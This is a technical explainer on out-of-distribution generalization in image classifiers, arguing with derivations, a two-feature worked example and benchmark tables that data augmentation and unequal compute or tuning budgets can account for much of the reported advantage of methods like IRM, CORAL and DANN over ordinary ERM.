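# Why data augmentation and compute budgets can erase differences between out-of-distribution generalization methods in image benchmarks

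## The methods, the benchmarks and the gap between them

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization is a trained model's ability to stay accurate on data that differ from its training data. Image classifiers often lack it. A network trained on photographs may fail on sketches of the same objects, and one trained on images from some wildlife cameras may fail on images from a new camera. Over more than a decade, researchers have proposed dozens of training algorithms to address this, and the papers that introduce them usually report better accuracy on unfamiliar images than ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM). Much of that advantage tends to disappear when researchers rerun the algorithms under equal conditions, as *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found with a testbed named DomainBed. The literature review in *High-Rate Mixout*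 (2025) reaches the same conclusion, as does *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) under the heading "ERM is hard to beat". *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on video, audio and sensor data and described the gains of specialised methods as marginal, although the best methods had a much larger lead on one task, diagnosing motor faults. The question is how a method can outperform ordinary training in its own paper and only match it in the next, when neither paper need contain an error.

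### Domains, ordinary training and the gap

A domain is a set of images collected or drawn in one way, such as photographs, sketches, or the pictures from one camera trap. *Domain Generalization* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) formally defines it as a joint probability distribution over images and labels, so two domains can differ in how the images look, how common each class is, or how images and labels go together. Domain generalization is the task of training on several domains and testing on another that contributed no images to training, labelled or unlabelled. If unlabelled images from the test domain are available for training, the task is called domain adaptation. Blanchard and colleagues originally posed the domain generalization problem in 2011 to automate the sorting of blood cells, where every patient is a new domain and collecting each new patient's data for retraining is impractical.

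Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). It pools the images of all training domains, ignores where each came from, and looks for the classifier $f$ with the lowest average loss:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a training image, $y_i$ its label, $n$ the number of images, and $\ell$ a loss that grows as the prediction gets worse. An OOD method is a training algorithm that adds something to ERM to raise OOD accuracy, meaning accuracy on test images from a different distribution than the training images. A method's gap is its OOD accuracy minus that of ERM, in percentage points. The gap can therefore widen either because the method is better or because the ERM baseline was run carelessly.

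### What the methods add

A deep classifier turns an image into a vector of numbers, its features, and its last layer turns the features into a class. Feature-alignment methods add an invariance penalty to the loss, a term that grows when the features have different distributions in different domains. CORAL penalises the squared distance between the feature covariance matrices of two domains. *Deep CORAL* (Sun and Saenko, 2016) brought this method to deep networks for domain adaptation, where one of the two domains is the unlabelled test domain. In domain generalization, the penalty compares the training domains with each other, and researchers usually match the feature means as well. MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) maps the features into a richer mathematical space and compares the domains' averages there. DANN (domain-adversarial neural network) replaces the fixed distance with a second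 network that learns to predict an image's domain from its features, while the first network learns features that make the second one fail.

An alignment penalty has to be combined with a classification loss. Sun and Saenko point out that a network could otherwise bring the penalty to zero by mapping every image to a single point, which would make the classes indistinguishable. Researchers therefore have to choose how to weight the two. Zhou and colleagues also question the approach itself, because features that match across the training domains need not match in the test domain, which was not used to align them.

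Invariant prediction starts from a different complaint. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, argue that even a truly informative feature can be distributed differently in different places, so that forcing its distributions together enforces the wrong invariance. Their example is a classifier of cows and camels. Suppose that green pasture lies behind 80% of the cows in one training domain and behind 90% in another. Pasture helps to predict "cow" in both, but the strength of the link varies, which marks it as unreliable. The shape of the animal should predict "cow" equally well everywhere. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) therefore looks for a representation of the image on top of which one and the same classifier is optimal in every training domain. Solved exactly, this would need an optimization inside an optimization, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace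 it in practice with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi} \; \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\lVert \nabla_{w\,|\,w=1.0}\, R^e(w\cdot\Phi) \big\rVert^2 \Big]$$

In this formula $\Phi$ is the whole predictor, $R^e$ is its average loss in training domain $e$, and $w$ is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. The gradient measures how fast the loss in that domain would change if the predictor's output were scaled slightly up or down. If the gradient is zero in every domain, no small rescaling would improve the fit in any of them, and this is used as the sign of a shared optimum. $\lambda$ sets how heavily departures from that condition are penalized. At $\lambda = 0$ only the losses remain, which is ERM with each domain counted equally.

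GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimization) changes how much each domain counts and has no invariance penalty. It tries to minimize the loss on the worst training domain, in practice by giving more weight to domains whose losses are currently high. It was originally used for test sets that contain the training domains in different proportions, which is a somewhat different problem from generalizing to an entirely new domain.

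MLDG (meta-learning for domain generalization) simulates testing on unseen domains during training. At each step it divides the training domains into two groups, makes a trial update on one group, and then adjusts the network so that such an update also lowers the error on the other group. Differentiating through the update requires second derivatives, which take extra time and memory to compute.

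A self-supervised side task is a second training task whose answers can be derived from the images themselves, such as putting the shuffled pieces of a picture back in order. The reasoning is that features used for both tasks will be less specialised to the look of the training images. Unlike alignment, IRM, GroupDRO and MLDG, this approach does not require a record of which domain each image belongs to.

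### What changes from domain to domain

Researchers usually test these methods on the benchmarks below. The counts for the first five come from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. The rest belong to *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled from practical applications.

| Benchmark | Domains | Images | Classes | Main change between domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
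| PACS | art, cartoons, photos, sketches | 9,991 | 7 | style |
| VLCS | four photo collections | 10,729 | 5 | scene and viewpoint |
| OfficeHome | art, clipart, product, real | 15,588 | 65 | style |
| TerraIncognita | camera traps at four locations | 24,788 | 10 | location |
| DomainNet | clipart, infograph, painting, quickdraw, real, sketch | 586,575 | 345 | style |
| iWildCam | 323 camera traps | 203,029 | 182 | camera and its surroundings |
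| Camelyon17 | 5 hospitals | 455,954 | 2 | staining of tissue slides |
| RxRx1 | 51 laboratory batches | 125,510 | 1,139 | conditions of the experiment |
| FMoW | satellite images by year and world region | 523,846 | 62 | time and place |

The domains in PACS differ in style, so a dog is a photograph in one and a line drawing in another. VLCS contains only photographs, but the scenes range from city to countryside and the collections favour different viewpoints. Camera traps differ in many ways at once, including the light, the colours, the camera angle, the vegetation and how often each species appears. WILDS has two more image datasets for tasks other than classification. One involves estimating household wealth from satellite pictures of new countries, and the other involves finding the heads of wheat plants in fields on other continents.

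Koh and colleagues consider a split such as cartoons against photos a useful controlled test, but one that seldom resembles the shifts found in real deployment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say something similar about their own testbed, noting that anyone who needed to classify cartoons would label a few. They also distinguish these datasets from Colored MNIST, an artificial set of red and blue handwritten digits. In PACS or TerraIncognita, the domain changes the images but probably not their relation to the labels. That relation does change in Colored MNIST, because the strength of the correlation between colour and label varies by domain. Arjovsky and colleagues designed IRM for this kind of shift.

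iWildCam uses macro F1, which gives rare species the same weight as common ones, and FMoW uses accuracy in the worst region. Koh and colleagues also have a column headed "Gap", but it shows the drop in ERM's own performance from familiar to unfamiliar data.

### The test and the choice of settings

PACS and similar benchmarks use leave-one-domain-out evaluation. For PACS, researchers train a model on art, cartoons and photos, test it on sketches, then repeat this with each of the other domains held out and average the four accuracies. WILDS uses fixed splits instead. In its iWildCam dataset, for example, the training, validation and test photos come from separate cameras.

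Each run needs hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate or the $\lambda$ of IRM. In an ordinary benchmark, researchers try several values and keep the one that does best on held-out images resembling the test set. In domain generalization, by definition, no such images are available. With training-domain validation, researchers instead hold back part of each training domain (a fifth, in DomainBed), pool these parts, and keep the setting with the highest accuracy on them. However, high accuracy on the training domains may not carry over to the new one.

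Oracle selection keeps the setting with the highest accuracy on images from the test domain, which a real user would not have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report oracle results but do not accept them as a valid benchmark, and they limit each algorithm to 20 test-domain evaluations, one per setting, at the end of training, with no early stopping. An oracle result can still show whether a good setting exists. Oracle results become a problem when a paper compares an oracle-tuned method with ERM tuned without the oracle, or does not state its selection rule. The WILDS protocol lies between these two rules. Its validation images come from domains that are new to the model and different from the test domains.

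### What else can differ between two papers

When one paper reports a method's result on a benchmark and another reports ERM's, the algorithm is only one of the reasons the two results differ.

Data augmentation, which means making random changes to training images that leave the label valid, is rarely identical across papers. Most use random crops, horizontal flips, colour jitter and occasional conversion to grey, but at different strengths. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) increases the colour jitter on all datasets to suit its method. It also tests ERM at several strengths on OfficeHome, a comparison that many papers leave out.

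The number of settings tried also differs. DomainBed draws 20 at random for each algorithm and test domain, while Dong and colleagues try the default and ten random ones. Training may run for a fixed number of steps or use early stopping, which keeps the network from the point when its validation score peaked. Early work on PACS and VLCS mostly used ResNet-18 as the backbone, the large network that computes the features, while DomainBed uses the deeper ResNet-50. Backbones almost always start with weights pretrained on another dataset, usually the photo collection ImageNet, so changing the pretrained network changes the starting point.

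*Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) lists two results for ERM on TerraIncognita in the same table, both with a ResNet-50. The result copied from an earlier benchmark is 46.1% (± 1.8 points), and the result from the researchers' own rerun is 49.0% (± 0.8 points). Chance may explain part of the difference. Even so, a new method would look 2.9 points better when compared with the copied result than when compared with the rerun.

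### Three kinds of compute budget

Several of these differences come down to computing power, and the phrase "compute budget" covers three separate expenses.

The tuning budget is the number of hyperparameter settings tried before one is chosen. A larger budget improves the chance of finding a good setting but doesn't change how each individual run is trained. Some methods need more tuning than others. ERM has few settings, mainly the learning rate, the batch size and some regularization, whereas IRM adds a $\lambda$ that DomainBed samples from between 0.1 and 100,000. Researchers who tune a new method for weeks but run the baseline at its default values give the two very different tuning budgets, often without meaning to. Tuning all methods equally takes a lot of compute. Dong and colleagues trained 7,402 networks to compare nine methods on six datasets.

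The training budget is the compute used to train one final model. It grows with the number of training steps and with the compute per step, which is higher for methods such as MLDG, which uses second derivatives, and DANN, which trains an additional network. Training several models and averaging them also increases the budget. This extra compute changes the model itself, and ERM could often use the same amount in another way, for instance by training longer.

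The pretraining budget is the compute used to train the backbone before the experiment begins. It determines which features every method starts with. Within one paper, ERM and its rival normally share the same backbone, so the gap between them doesn't reflect a difference in pretraining. It does when a paper compares its own result with an ERM figure from a weaker backbone.

In a compute-matched comparison, every method, including ERM, has the same total compute budget. Running the same number of trials for each method does not guarantee this. If one step of a method takes twice as much compute as a step of ERM, then twenty trials of that method take twice as much compute as twenty ERM trials with the same number of steps.

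## How augmentation does the work of an invariance method

Data augmentation gets more training data out of the same images, and it also changes what ERM optimizes. When researchers train a network on the same dog in many colours, always with the label "dog", its loss goes up whenever its prediction depends on the colour. For squared loss, the increase is exactly the variance of the prediction across the colours. ERM with augmentation therefore already includes a penalty much like the ones that OOD methods add, but computed across altered copies of an image instead of across domains.

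### The penalty inside the augmented loss

In practice, the training program draws one random transformation for each image at each step. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, point out that such a step follows, on average, the gradient of a loss averaged over all the transformations. Augmented ERM therefore minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_T\big[\ell\big(f(Tx_i),\,y_i\big)\big]$$

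where $T$ is the random transformation, $\mathbb{E}_T$ is the average over its possible values, and the label $y_i$ stays the same.

Take squared loss and let $\bar f(x) = \mathbb{E}_T f(Tx)$ be the average prediction over all versions of an image. The error on one version has two parts:

$$f(Tx) - y = \big[f(Tx) - \bar f(x)\big] + \big[\bar f(x) - y\big]$$

Squaring this and averaging over $T$ produces two squares and a cross term. The cross term is zero, because the first bracket averages to zero and the second does not depend on $T$. What remains is

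$$\mathbb{E}_T\big(f(Tx)-y\big)^2 = \big(\bar f(x)-y\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_T\, f(Tx)$$

Suppose a network outputs 0.9 for a photo of a dog and 0.3 for a recoloured copy, and the correct output for both is 1. The squared errors are 0.01 and 0.49, which average 0.25. The mean prediction is 0.6, with a squared error of 0.16, and the variance of the two predictions is 0.09. Adding 0.16 and 0.09 also gives 0.25. For any network and any transformation, the average squared error equals the squared error of the mean prediction plus the variance of the predictions, and the variance doesn't depend on the label.

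Classifiers usually train with other losses, for which the split is approximate. *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation* (2018) derives it for smooth convex losses and a linear classifier on fixed features by expanding the loss around the average features of each image's transformed copies. Up to second order, and written in terms of the classifier's output $f$, the result is

$$\mathbb{E}_T\,\ell\big(f(Tx),y\big) \approx \ell\big(\bar f(x),y\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell''\big(\bar f(x)\big)\,\mathrm{Var}_T\, f(Tx)$$

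Here $\ell''$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the output. For squared loss it equals 2, and the identity is exact again. For logistic loss, the standard loss for two classes, it equals $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of one class. This is 0.25 when both classes are predicted to be equally likely and about 0.01 when one class has a predicted probability of 99%. The built-in penalty is therefore about 25 times weaker on images classified with 99% confidence than on images where the prediction is evenly split, at least for small transformations.

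*A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation* tests the approximation by comparing training on it with training with real augmentation, using rotations, crops and blur on two small-image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photos). Including the variance term clearly improved the approximation. In LeNet, a small convolutional network, the averaging term alone gave almost the same model as no augmentation, which suggests that the variance penalty accounts for most of augmentation's effect in networks that learn their own features. However, the theory assumes that transformations change the features only slightly, and it does not hold exactly for deep networks. Repainting a photo in the style of a cartoon is a larger change, so for such augmentations the second-order formula can indicate the direction of the effect but estimates its size poorly.

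The same expansion can be applied at a middle layer of a network, where it gives a penalty on how much an image's features vary across its transformed copies. This penalty resembles the feature alignment of CORAL or MMD. Aligning features between domains can penalize real differences in content, such as one domain containing more dogs. Augmentation avoids this by comparing an image with altered copies of itself, and it does not need domain labels.

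Reducing variance through augmentation can also introduce bias. Chen and colleagues first consider data with an exact symmetry, meaning that a transformed image is as likely to occur as the original. Averaging any estimate over the transformations then lowers its variance without changing its expected value. If the symmetry is only approximate, averaging also introduces a bias that depends on how far the transformed data lie from the originals, and they conclude that augmentation may then fail to help. Their analysis concerns accuracy on the training distribution. In OOD generalization, that bias can be the purpose of the augmentation, because the training distribution contains correlations that the test domain will not have.

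### A worked example with two features

We can calculate the effect in a model with two features. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature, like the shape of a cow, is $x_1 = y + \text{noise}$ in every domain. The second is $x_2 = a\,y + \text{noise}$, with $a = +1$ in training and $a = -1$ in the test domain, like a pasture that appears with cows in training and with camels in the test domain. The two noise terms are independent and Gaussian, with variance 1. Augmentation adds more noise, of variance $v$, to $x_2$ during training only.

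ERM weights each feature by its signal divided by its noise variance. If $x_1$ has a weight of 1, then $x_2$ has a weight of $u = 1/(1+v)$, and the classifier predicts the sign of $x_1 + u x_2$. In the test domain this sum has mean $(1-u)y$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{1+u^2}$. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the accuracies are

$$\text{test: } \Phi\!\left(\frac{1-u}{\sqrt{1+u^2}}\right) \qquad \text{training distribution: } \Phi\!\left(\frac{1+u}{\sqrt{1+u^2}}\right)$$

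The invariant predictor uses only $x_1$ and is right 84.1% of the time in both domains. The table shows its lead over ERM in the test domain.

| Added noise variance $v$ | Weight on $x_2$ | ERM test accuracy | Lead of invariant predictor | ERM accuracy on training distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% | 34.1 points | 92.1% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 67.3% | 16.9 points | 91.0% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 76.7% | 7.5 points | 88.7% |
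| 9 | 0.1 | 81.5% | 2.7 points | 86.3% |
| 99 | 0.01 | 83.9% | 0.2 points | 84.4% |

A perfect invariance method would beat plain ERM by 34 points. If the baseline used strong augmentation of $x_2$, the same method would lead by less than 3 points.

Because $x_2$ is useful in the training domain, making it noisy lowers accuracy there from 92.1% to 86.3% at $v = 9$, as the last column shows. Training-domain validation would therefore choose $v = 0$, the worst setting for the test domain. Researchers need another reason to use the augmentation, such as knowing that backgrounds will change.

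The augmentation also has to target the right feature. Adding the noise to $x_1$ instead makes the classifier rely more on $x_2$, and test accuracy at $v = 9$ drops to 18.5%, far below chance. If both features get the same amount of noise, their weights stay equal and accuracy stays at 50%.

Partial coverage can be nearly as bad. If we add a third feature, $x_3 = a\,y + \text{noise}$, which behaves like $x_2$ but isn't changed by the augmentation, test accuracy is 28.2% without augmentation and 47.2% at $v = 9$. It never rises above 50%, no matter how much noise the augmentation adds to $x_2$. The invariant predictor still reaches 84.1%.

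### What is left for an explicit penalty

When the transformations cover the difference between the domains, an explicit penalty on the same transformations only strengthens a term that is already in the loss. For squared loss, the noise on $x_2$ adds $v w_2^2$ to the loss, where $w_2$ is the weight on $x_2$. Suppose a researcher also adds $\lambda$ times the variance of the prediction across transformations. The total becomes

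$$\mathbb{E}\big(y - w_1x_1 - w_2x_2\big)^2 + (1+\lambda)\,v\,w_2^2$$

A penalty with $\lambda = 2$ on top of noise with $v = 3$ therefore gives the same classifier as noise with $v = 9$ and no penalty. In *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025) show that a penalty can similarly replace stronger augmentation in a more general linear model. They add a term based on the averaged prediction for each setting of the augmentation, and weight the ordinary loss by $\alpha$. The resulting classifier does best against the worst augmentation in a set whose covariance is $1 + 1/\alpha$ times that of the original augmentation. In the two-feature example, their method is equivalent to the penalty above with $\lambda = 1/\alpha$.

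An experiment by Akbar and colleagues with an optical device shows how little the extra term can add to augmentation. A screen displays images of 3 × 3 pixels, and the task is to predict the voltage at a light sensor while a hidden pair of lights disturbs both the recorded image and the sensor. The error measure is 0 for the true relation and 1 for a pure artefact of the hidden lights. ERM scored 0.83 on average over 12 datasets. Randomly rearranging the pixels lowered the error to 0.51, and adding the extra term gave 0.53 or 0.54. Augmenting with Gaussian noise instead gave 0.71, which the extra term lowered to between 0.64 and 0.66. Akbar and colleagues read their results as favouring the extra term, but it never beat augmentation alone by more than the standard errors in these cases.

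An explicit penalty can add more in a network with millions of weights than in a linear model. The penalty implicit in augmentation acts only at the training images, so predictions may still vary across transformations of new images. It also weakens as the classifier becomes confident, whereas a penalty with a fixed weight does not. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) compares augmentation with averaging a network's predictions over the transformations, which removes the variance directly. It concludes that averaging works better than augmentation, and that augmentation works better than using neither. Wang and Wu (2022), in *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation*, choose the augmentation with the worst effect and penalize the squared distance between the representations of an image and its altered copy.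 They report that this outperforms methods designed for particular shifts. This is evidence that a penalty can help on top of augmentation, but their penalty aligns copies of an image and does not use domain labels.

When the transformations miss part of the difference, as with $x_3$, more augmentation of the same kind cannot remove the remaining error. One possible source of the missing information is a penalty that compares training domains, but it needs at least two domains in which $a$ differs. If $a = +1$ throughout training, $x_1$ and $x_3$ appear equally reliable, so neither IRM nor CORAL can distinguish them by reliability. Augmentation does not need this variation in the training domains, but it does require a person to know what will change.

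### Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST, the artificial digit set on which Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM, is close to an image version of the two-feature example. Digits 0 to 4 have the label 0 and digits 5 to 9 the label 1, but a random quarter of the labels are then flipped. Each digit gets the colour assigned to its final label, except for 20% of digits in the first training domain, 10% in the second and 90% in the test domain, which get the other colour.

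Colour therefore predicts the label correctly for about 85% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Because some labels were flipped, the digit's shape can predict the label correctly for only 75% of the images in both sets. The results below are averages over ten runs, with standard deviations.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% ± 0.2 | 17.1% ± 0.6 |
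| IRM | 70.8% ± 0.9 | 66.9% ± 2.5 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% ± 0.2 | 73.0% ± 0.4 |
| Best possible predictor that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |

IRM leads ordinary ERM by almost 50 points, but ERM trained on grey images leads IRM by 6. Greyscale conversion is the limit of colour augmentation. It removes colour altogether, as a very large $v$ does to $x_2$, whereas random recolouring would only make colour unreliable. As expected, ERM trained on grey images is also 13.9 points less accurate on the training domains than ordinary ERM.

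Arjovsky and colleagues included the greyscale model as a reference point and called it an oracle. Unlike in oracle selection, the word here means that the person who removes the colour knows in advance that colour is misleading. IRM has to infer this by comparing the two training domains, and the result fairly shows what it achieves without that knowledge. But the result is a poor argument for using IRM on photographs when the expected change is in colour or lighting, because a researcher who expects such a change can augment for it.

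Choosing the right augmentation requires knowing which feature is unreliable. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) includes variants of Colored MNIST in which colour is the reliable feature and the digit is not. Greyscale conversion would then remove the feature the classifier needs. An invariance penalty should have an advantage here because it doesn't assume which feature is reliable, but the paper also finds cases where the usual IRM penalty fails when colour is the invariant feature.

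### Augmentation as a simulated intervention

*Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (Ilse, Tomczak and Forré, 2020) proposes a causal model that explains when augmentation should help. In this model, a hidden common cause influences both the domain and the label. For example, the common cause could be the country where someone takes a photo, since a photo from Switzerland is more likely to show both a cow and a green pasture. The domain determines some features of the image, $h_d$, such as the colours of the landscape, and the label determines others, $h_y$, such as the shape of the animal. The common cause makes $h_d$ predictive of the label in the training data, even though replacing the pasture would not change which animal is in the photo.

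An intervention would break this link. Someone could move cows into the desert, or bring sand to the pasture, and take new photos. Researchers can rarely do that, but they can change the colours at random in the photos they have. This simulates an intervention if altering the finished image has the same effect as altering $h_d$ before the image was formed:

$$\mathrm{aug}\big(g(h_d, h_y)\big) = g\big(\mathrm{do}(h_d),\, h_y\big)$$

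Here $g$ is the process that produces an image from its features, and $\mathrm{do}(h_d)$ means setting the domain's features at random, independently of the label. Ilse and colleagues call the condition intervention-augmentation equivariance. It requires the augmentation to change the features that come from the domain but not those that come from the label.

Rotated MNIST meets the condition almost by construction. Its four domains contain digits turned by 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°, and Ilse and colleagues test on each one after training on the other three. ERM averaged 85.7%, DANN 87.4%, and a version of DANN that aligns features separately for each class 88.3%. ERM with random rotations through the full circle averaged 95.9%. Without rotations, ERM was weakest on 0° (75.4%) and 90° (79.6%), the two angles outside the range of the others. With rotations, it scored about 96% on both. They do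 not report DANN with random rotations, so the comparison shows how much of the shift the augmentation covers, but not whether adding DANN would help further.

The condition is stricter than the usual requirement that an augmentation preserve the label. A photo of a horse turned upside down still shows a horse, yet random rotations sharply reduced accuracy on PACS. Ilse and colleagues suggest that a classifier normally uses the fact that animals and people tend to be upright. More augmentation can also weaken a baseline. When they applied every transformation on their list at once, accuracy fell to 70.5% on Rotated MNIST and 58.8% on PACS, below the 85.7% and 67.1% that ERM reached without any of these augmentations.

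This can be reconciled with a theorem of Akbar and colleagues, which measures error as distance from the true causal relation. They prove, for a linear model with unlimited data, that augmentation never makes ERM worse if it leaves the true relation between image and outcome unchanged, and that it makes ERM strictly better only if it disturbs misleading features. But a classifier can also gain PACS accuracy from any shortcut that keeps working in the test domain, such as expecting animals to be upright, which is common in photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Removing such a shortcut may bring the classifier closer to the causal relation and still lower its benchmark score.

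Augmentation can help without covering every feature that the domain affects, according to a simulation by Ilse and colleagues. They generated data with five features caused by the domain and five caused by the label, and added strong noise to some of them before fitting a linear regression. When they added noise to all five domain features and none of the label features, ERM did as well as a model that used only the label features. When they also added noise to some label features, ERM still did better than it did without any noise, as long as at least three of the five domain features were among those with noise. That threshold is specific to this simulation. Nobody can count the features that a domain affects in real images, and Ilse and colleagues acknowledge that there is usually no way to check whether an augmentation covers them all.

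To choose an augmentation without looking at the test domain, the researchers train a classifier to recognise which domain an image comes from. They repeat this with each of ten transformations, such as changes of hue, rotations and flips, and keep the one that makes the domain hardest to recognise, along with any that do about equally well. On Colored MNIST, this selected changes of hue and small shifts of position. ERM with these two augmentations reached 74.1% in the test domain, compared with 66.9% for IRM and 68.7% for REx (risk extrapolation), a method that penalises differences in loss between domains, even though the researchers used the test domain to tune IRM and REx. However, the selection procedure uses domain labels, as IRM does, and a person had to include hue in the list of transformations.

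### Three routes to a vanished gap

If an OOD method outperforms plain ERM but matches ERM once both use the same augmentation, at least three different mechanisms could be responsible.

The two-feature example illustrates substitution. The augmentation makes ERM ignore the feature the method was built to ignore, so ERM's accuracy rises to the method's level. The method still works but has little left to correct. It could remain useful for a shift that nobody knows how to imitate with a transformation.

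Some augmentations interfere with alignment methods by mixing up the visible differences between images that domain labels are supposed to track. *Rethinking Domain Generalization Baselines* (2021) describes an augmentation that, with probability $p$, repaints an image in the style of another image from the same training batch. The other image may come from a different domain, so a photo can take on the style of a painting but keep the label "photo". With three equally represented training domains, about two thirds of the swaps use a style from a different domain. At $p = 0.75$, half of all images would have a style that doesn't match their domain label. At $p = 1$, the style would match the label only a third of the time, which is no better than chance.

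Under such mixing, the second network in DANN can learn little about domains from style, so it does little to make the first network remove style from its features. The CORAL penalty has a related problem. If every domain contains the same mixture of styles, the domains' feature statistics agree in this respect even when the features depend heavily on style. The penalty is then small even if the network is not invariant, and the method behaves much like ERM with augmentation. The selection procedure of Ilse and colleagues would make this worse for an alignment method, because it is designed to pick the transformations that best hide the domain.

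Interference does harm only if the penalty would otherwise have corrected something the augmentation misses. Final accuracies alone cannot distinguish interference from substitution, because the method ends up level with augmented ERM in both cases. An experiment could help separate the two by computing the classification loss on augmented images and the penalty on the originals, where the domain labels still fit. If the gap then reappeared, interference would be the more likely explanation.

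A shared accuracy ceiling can also hide differences between methods. On Colored MNIST, no predictor that ignores colour can be expected to exceed 75%, because a quarter of the labels are randomly flipped. ERM with the augmentations that Ilse and colleagues selected reaches 74.1%, so even a perfect invariance method could beat it by only 0.9 points. IRM's results on this task had a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs, so a handful of repetitions could easily miss a difference that small.

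## Experiments that give every method the same augmentation

To test whether an augmentation provides the same benefit as a method, researchers need the accuracy of ERM and of the method, each with and without the augmentation. They can then subtract ERM's accuracy from the method's in each setting. The difference with augmentation minus the difference without it is the interaction, and a negative interaction means that the augmentation helped ERM more than it helped the method. Few studies report all four accuracies, and the missing one is usually that of the older method trained with the new augmentation. Without it, readers can't tell whether that method would have kept its lead over ERM.

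### Style transfer on PACS, OfficeHome and VLCS

In *Rethinking Domain Generalization Baselines*, Borlino, D'Innocente and Tommasi report all four results for each of four OOD methods. Their augmentation repaints one training image in the style of another with a style-transfer network named AdaIN (adaptive instance normalization). An encoder first turns the image that supplies the content and the image that supplies the style into features. The features consist of many channels, each of which records how strongly one kind of pattern appears at every position. AdaIN then gives each channel of the content image the mean and standard deviation of the same channel in the style image. If these are $m_1$ and $s_1$ in the content image and $m_2$ and $s_2$ in the style image, a value $z$ in the content image becomes

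$$z_{\text{new}} = m_2 + \frac{s_2}{s_1}\,(z - m_1)$$

Suppose a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in a photo, and a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3 in a painting. A position with the value 3 in the photo gets the new value 5 + (3/1) × (3 − 2) = 8, which is still one standard deviation above the mean. The channel's overall level and contrast change, but its spatial pattern stays the same, which preserves the outline of a dog, for example. A decoder turns the new features back into an image, which keeps the photo's label.

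Borlino and colleagues trained AdaIN only on the training domains, so that no method had access to outside styles. This restriction had little effect on accuracy. With AlexNet, an older backbone, a version of AdaIN trained on outside photographs and paintings raised the baseline's PACS accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1%, a gain smaller than the standard deviation of about one point between runs.

The four methods work in different ways:

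- Rotation adds a side task, in which the network has to recognise whether an image is turned by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°.
- DG-MMLD sorts the training images into clusters and uses adversarial training, as DANN does, to align the features.
- Epi-FCR is a meta-learning method. It trains a feature extractor and a classifier by pairing each with a partner that is badly suited to the current domain.
- DDAIG trains a network to alter images so that they fool a domain classifier but keep their label. It is therefore a form of augmentation itself.

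The table gives average accuracy over the four test domains of PACS with a ResNet-18. The "original" setting uses horizontal flips and random crops.

| Method | Original | Gap | With style transfer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (ERM) | 78.50% | | 84.32% | |
| Rotation | 80.64% | +2.14 | 83.75% | −0.57 |
| DG-MMLD | 81.83% | +3.33 | 82.69% | −1.63 |
| Epi-FCR | 81.50% | +3.00 | 82.15% | −2.17 |
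| DDAIG | 79.68% | +1.18 | 83.63% | −0.69 |

With style transfer, all four methods became more accurate, but the baseline gained 5.82 points and overtook them. DG-MMLD gained 0.86 points, so its 3.33-point lead over the baseline became a 1.63-point deficit, an interaction of −4.96 points.

Most of the baseline's improvement came from the sketch test domain, where its accuracy rose from 67.0% to 81.6%. Its accuracy on photos fell by 0.9 points. Sketches have little colour or texture, so a network that has learned to ignore style has an advantage on them. DG-MMLD reached 72.3% on sketches without style transfer, which suggests that the method and the augmentation correct some of the same errors.

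With AlexNet, style transfer raised the baseline's accuracy from 71.80% to 77.31%. DG-MMLD went from 2.58 points above the baseline to 1.02 below it, and Epi-FCR went from 0.23 above to 4.78 below. DDAIG trailed the baseline both with and without style transfer. Rotation's lead shrank from 0.59 points to 0.28, which could easily be chance because the baseline's standard deviation between runs was 1.1 points.

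The effect was small on OfficeHome, where the researchers repainted only one image in ten. The baseline rose from 63.33% to 64.75%. DG-MMLD went from 0.42 points ahead of the baseline to 0.26 behind, and DDAIG went from 0.26 ahead to 0.43 behind. There was little advantage to remove, since these leads were small and the other two methods were already behind.

On VLCS, where style is not what changes between domains, style transfer left the baseline almost unchanged, at 72.31% compared with 72.49%. No method led the baseline in either setting. (The results for Rotation with style transfer are identical to the baseline's in all four test domains, which may be an error in the table.)

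The Rotation comparison is the cleanest of these because Borlino and colleagues built Rotation on their own baseline and trained both with the same settings. Rotation's gap over the baseline on PACS with ResNet-18 changed from +2.14 to −0.57. Mixing styles between domains can make domain labels wrong, but Rotation doesn't use them. Of the three explanations for a vanished gap, substitution is therefore more likely here than interference.

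The evidence for the other methods is weaker. Borlino and colleagues used previously published results where they could, so the PACS scores of DG-MMLD and Epi-FCR without style transfer come from earlier papers, while those with style transfer come from new runs. If the new runs were slightly worse for some unrelated reason, the comparison would exaggerate how much of the methods' lead disappeared with style transfer. The methods also did not all receive the augmentation in the same way. Epi-FCR got it only in its last training stage, because the earlier stage depends on knowing each image's domain. DDAIG's classifier also continued to train on DDAIG's own altered images.

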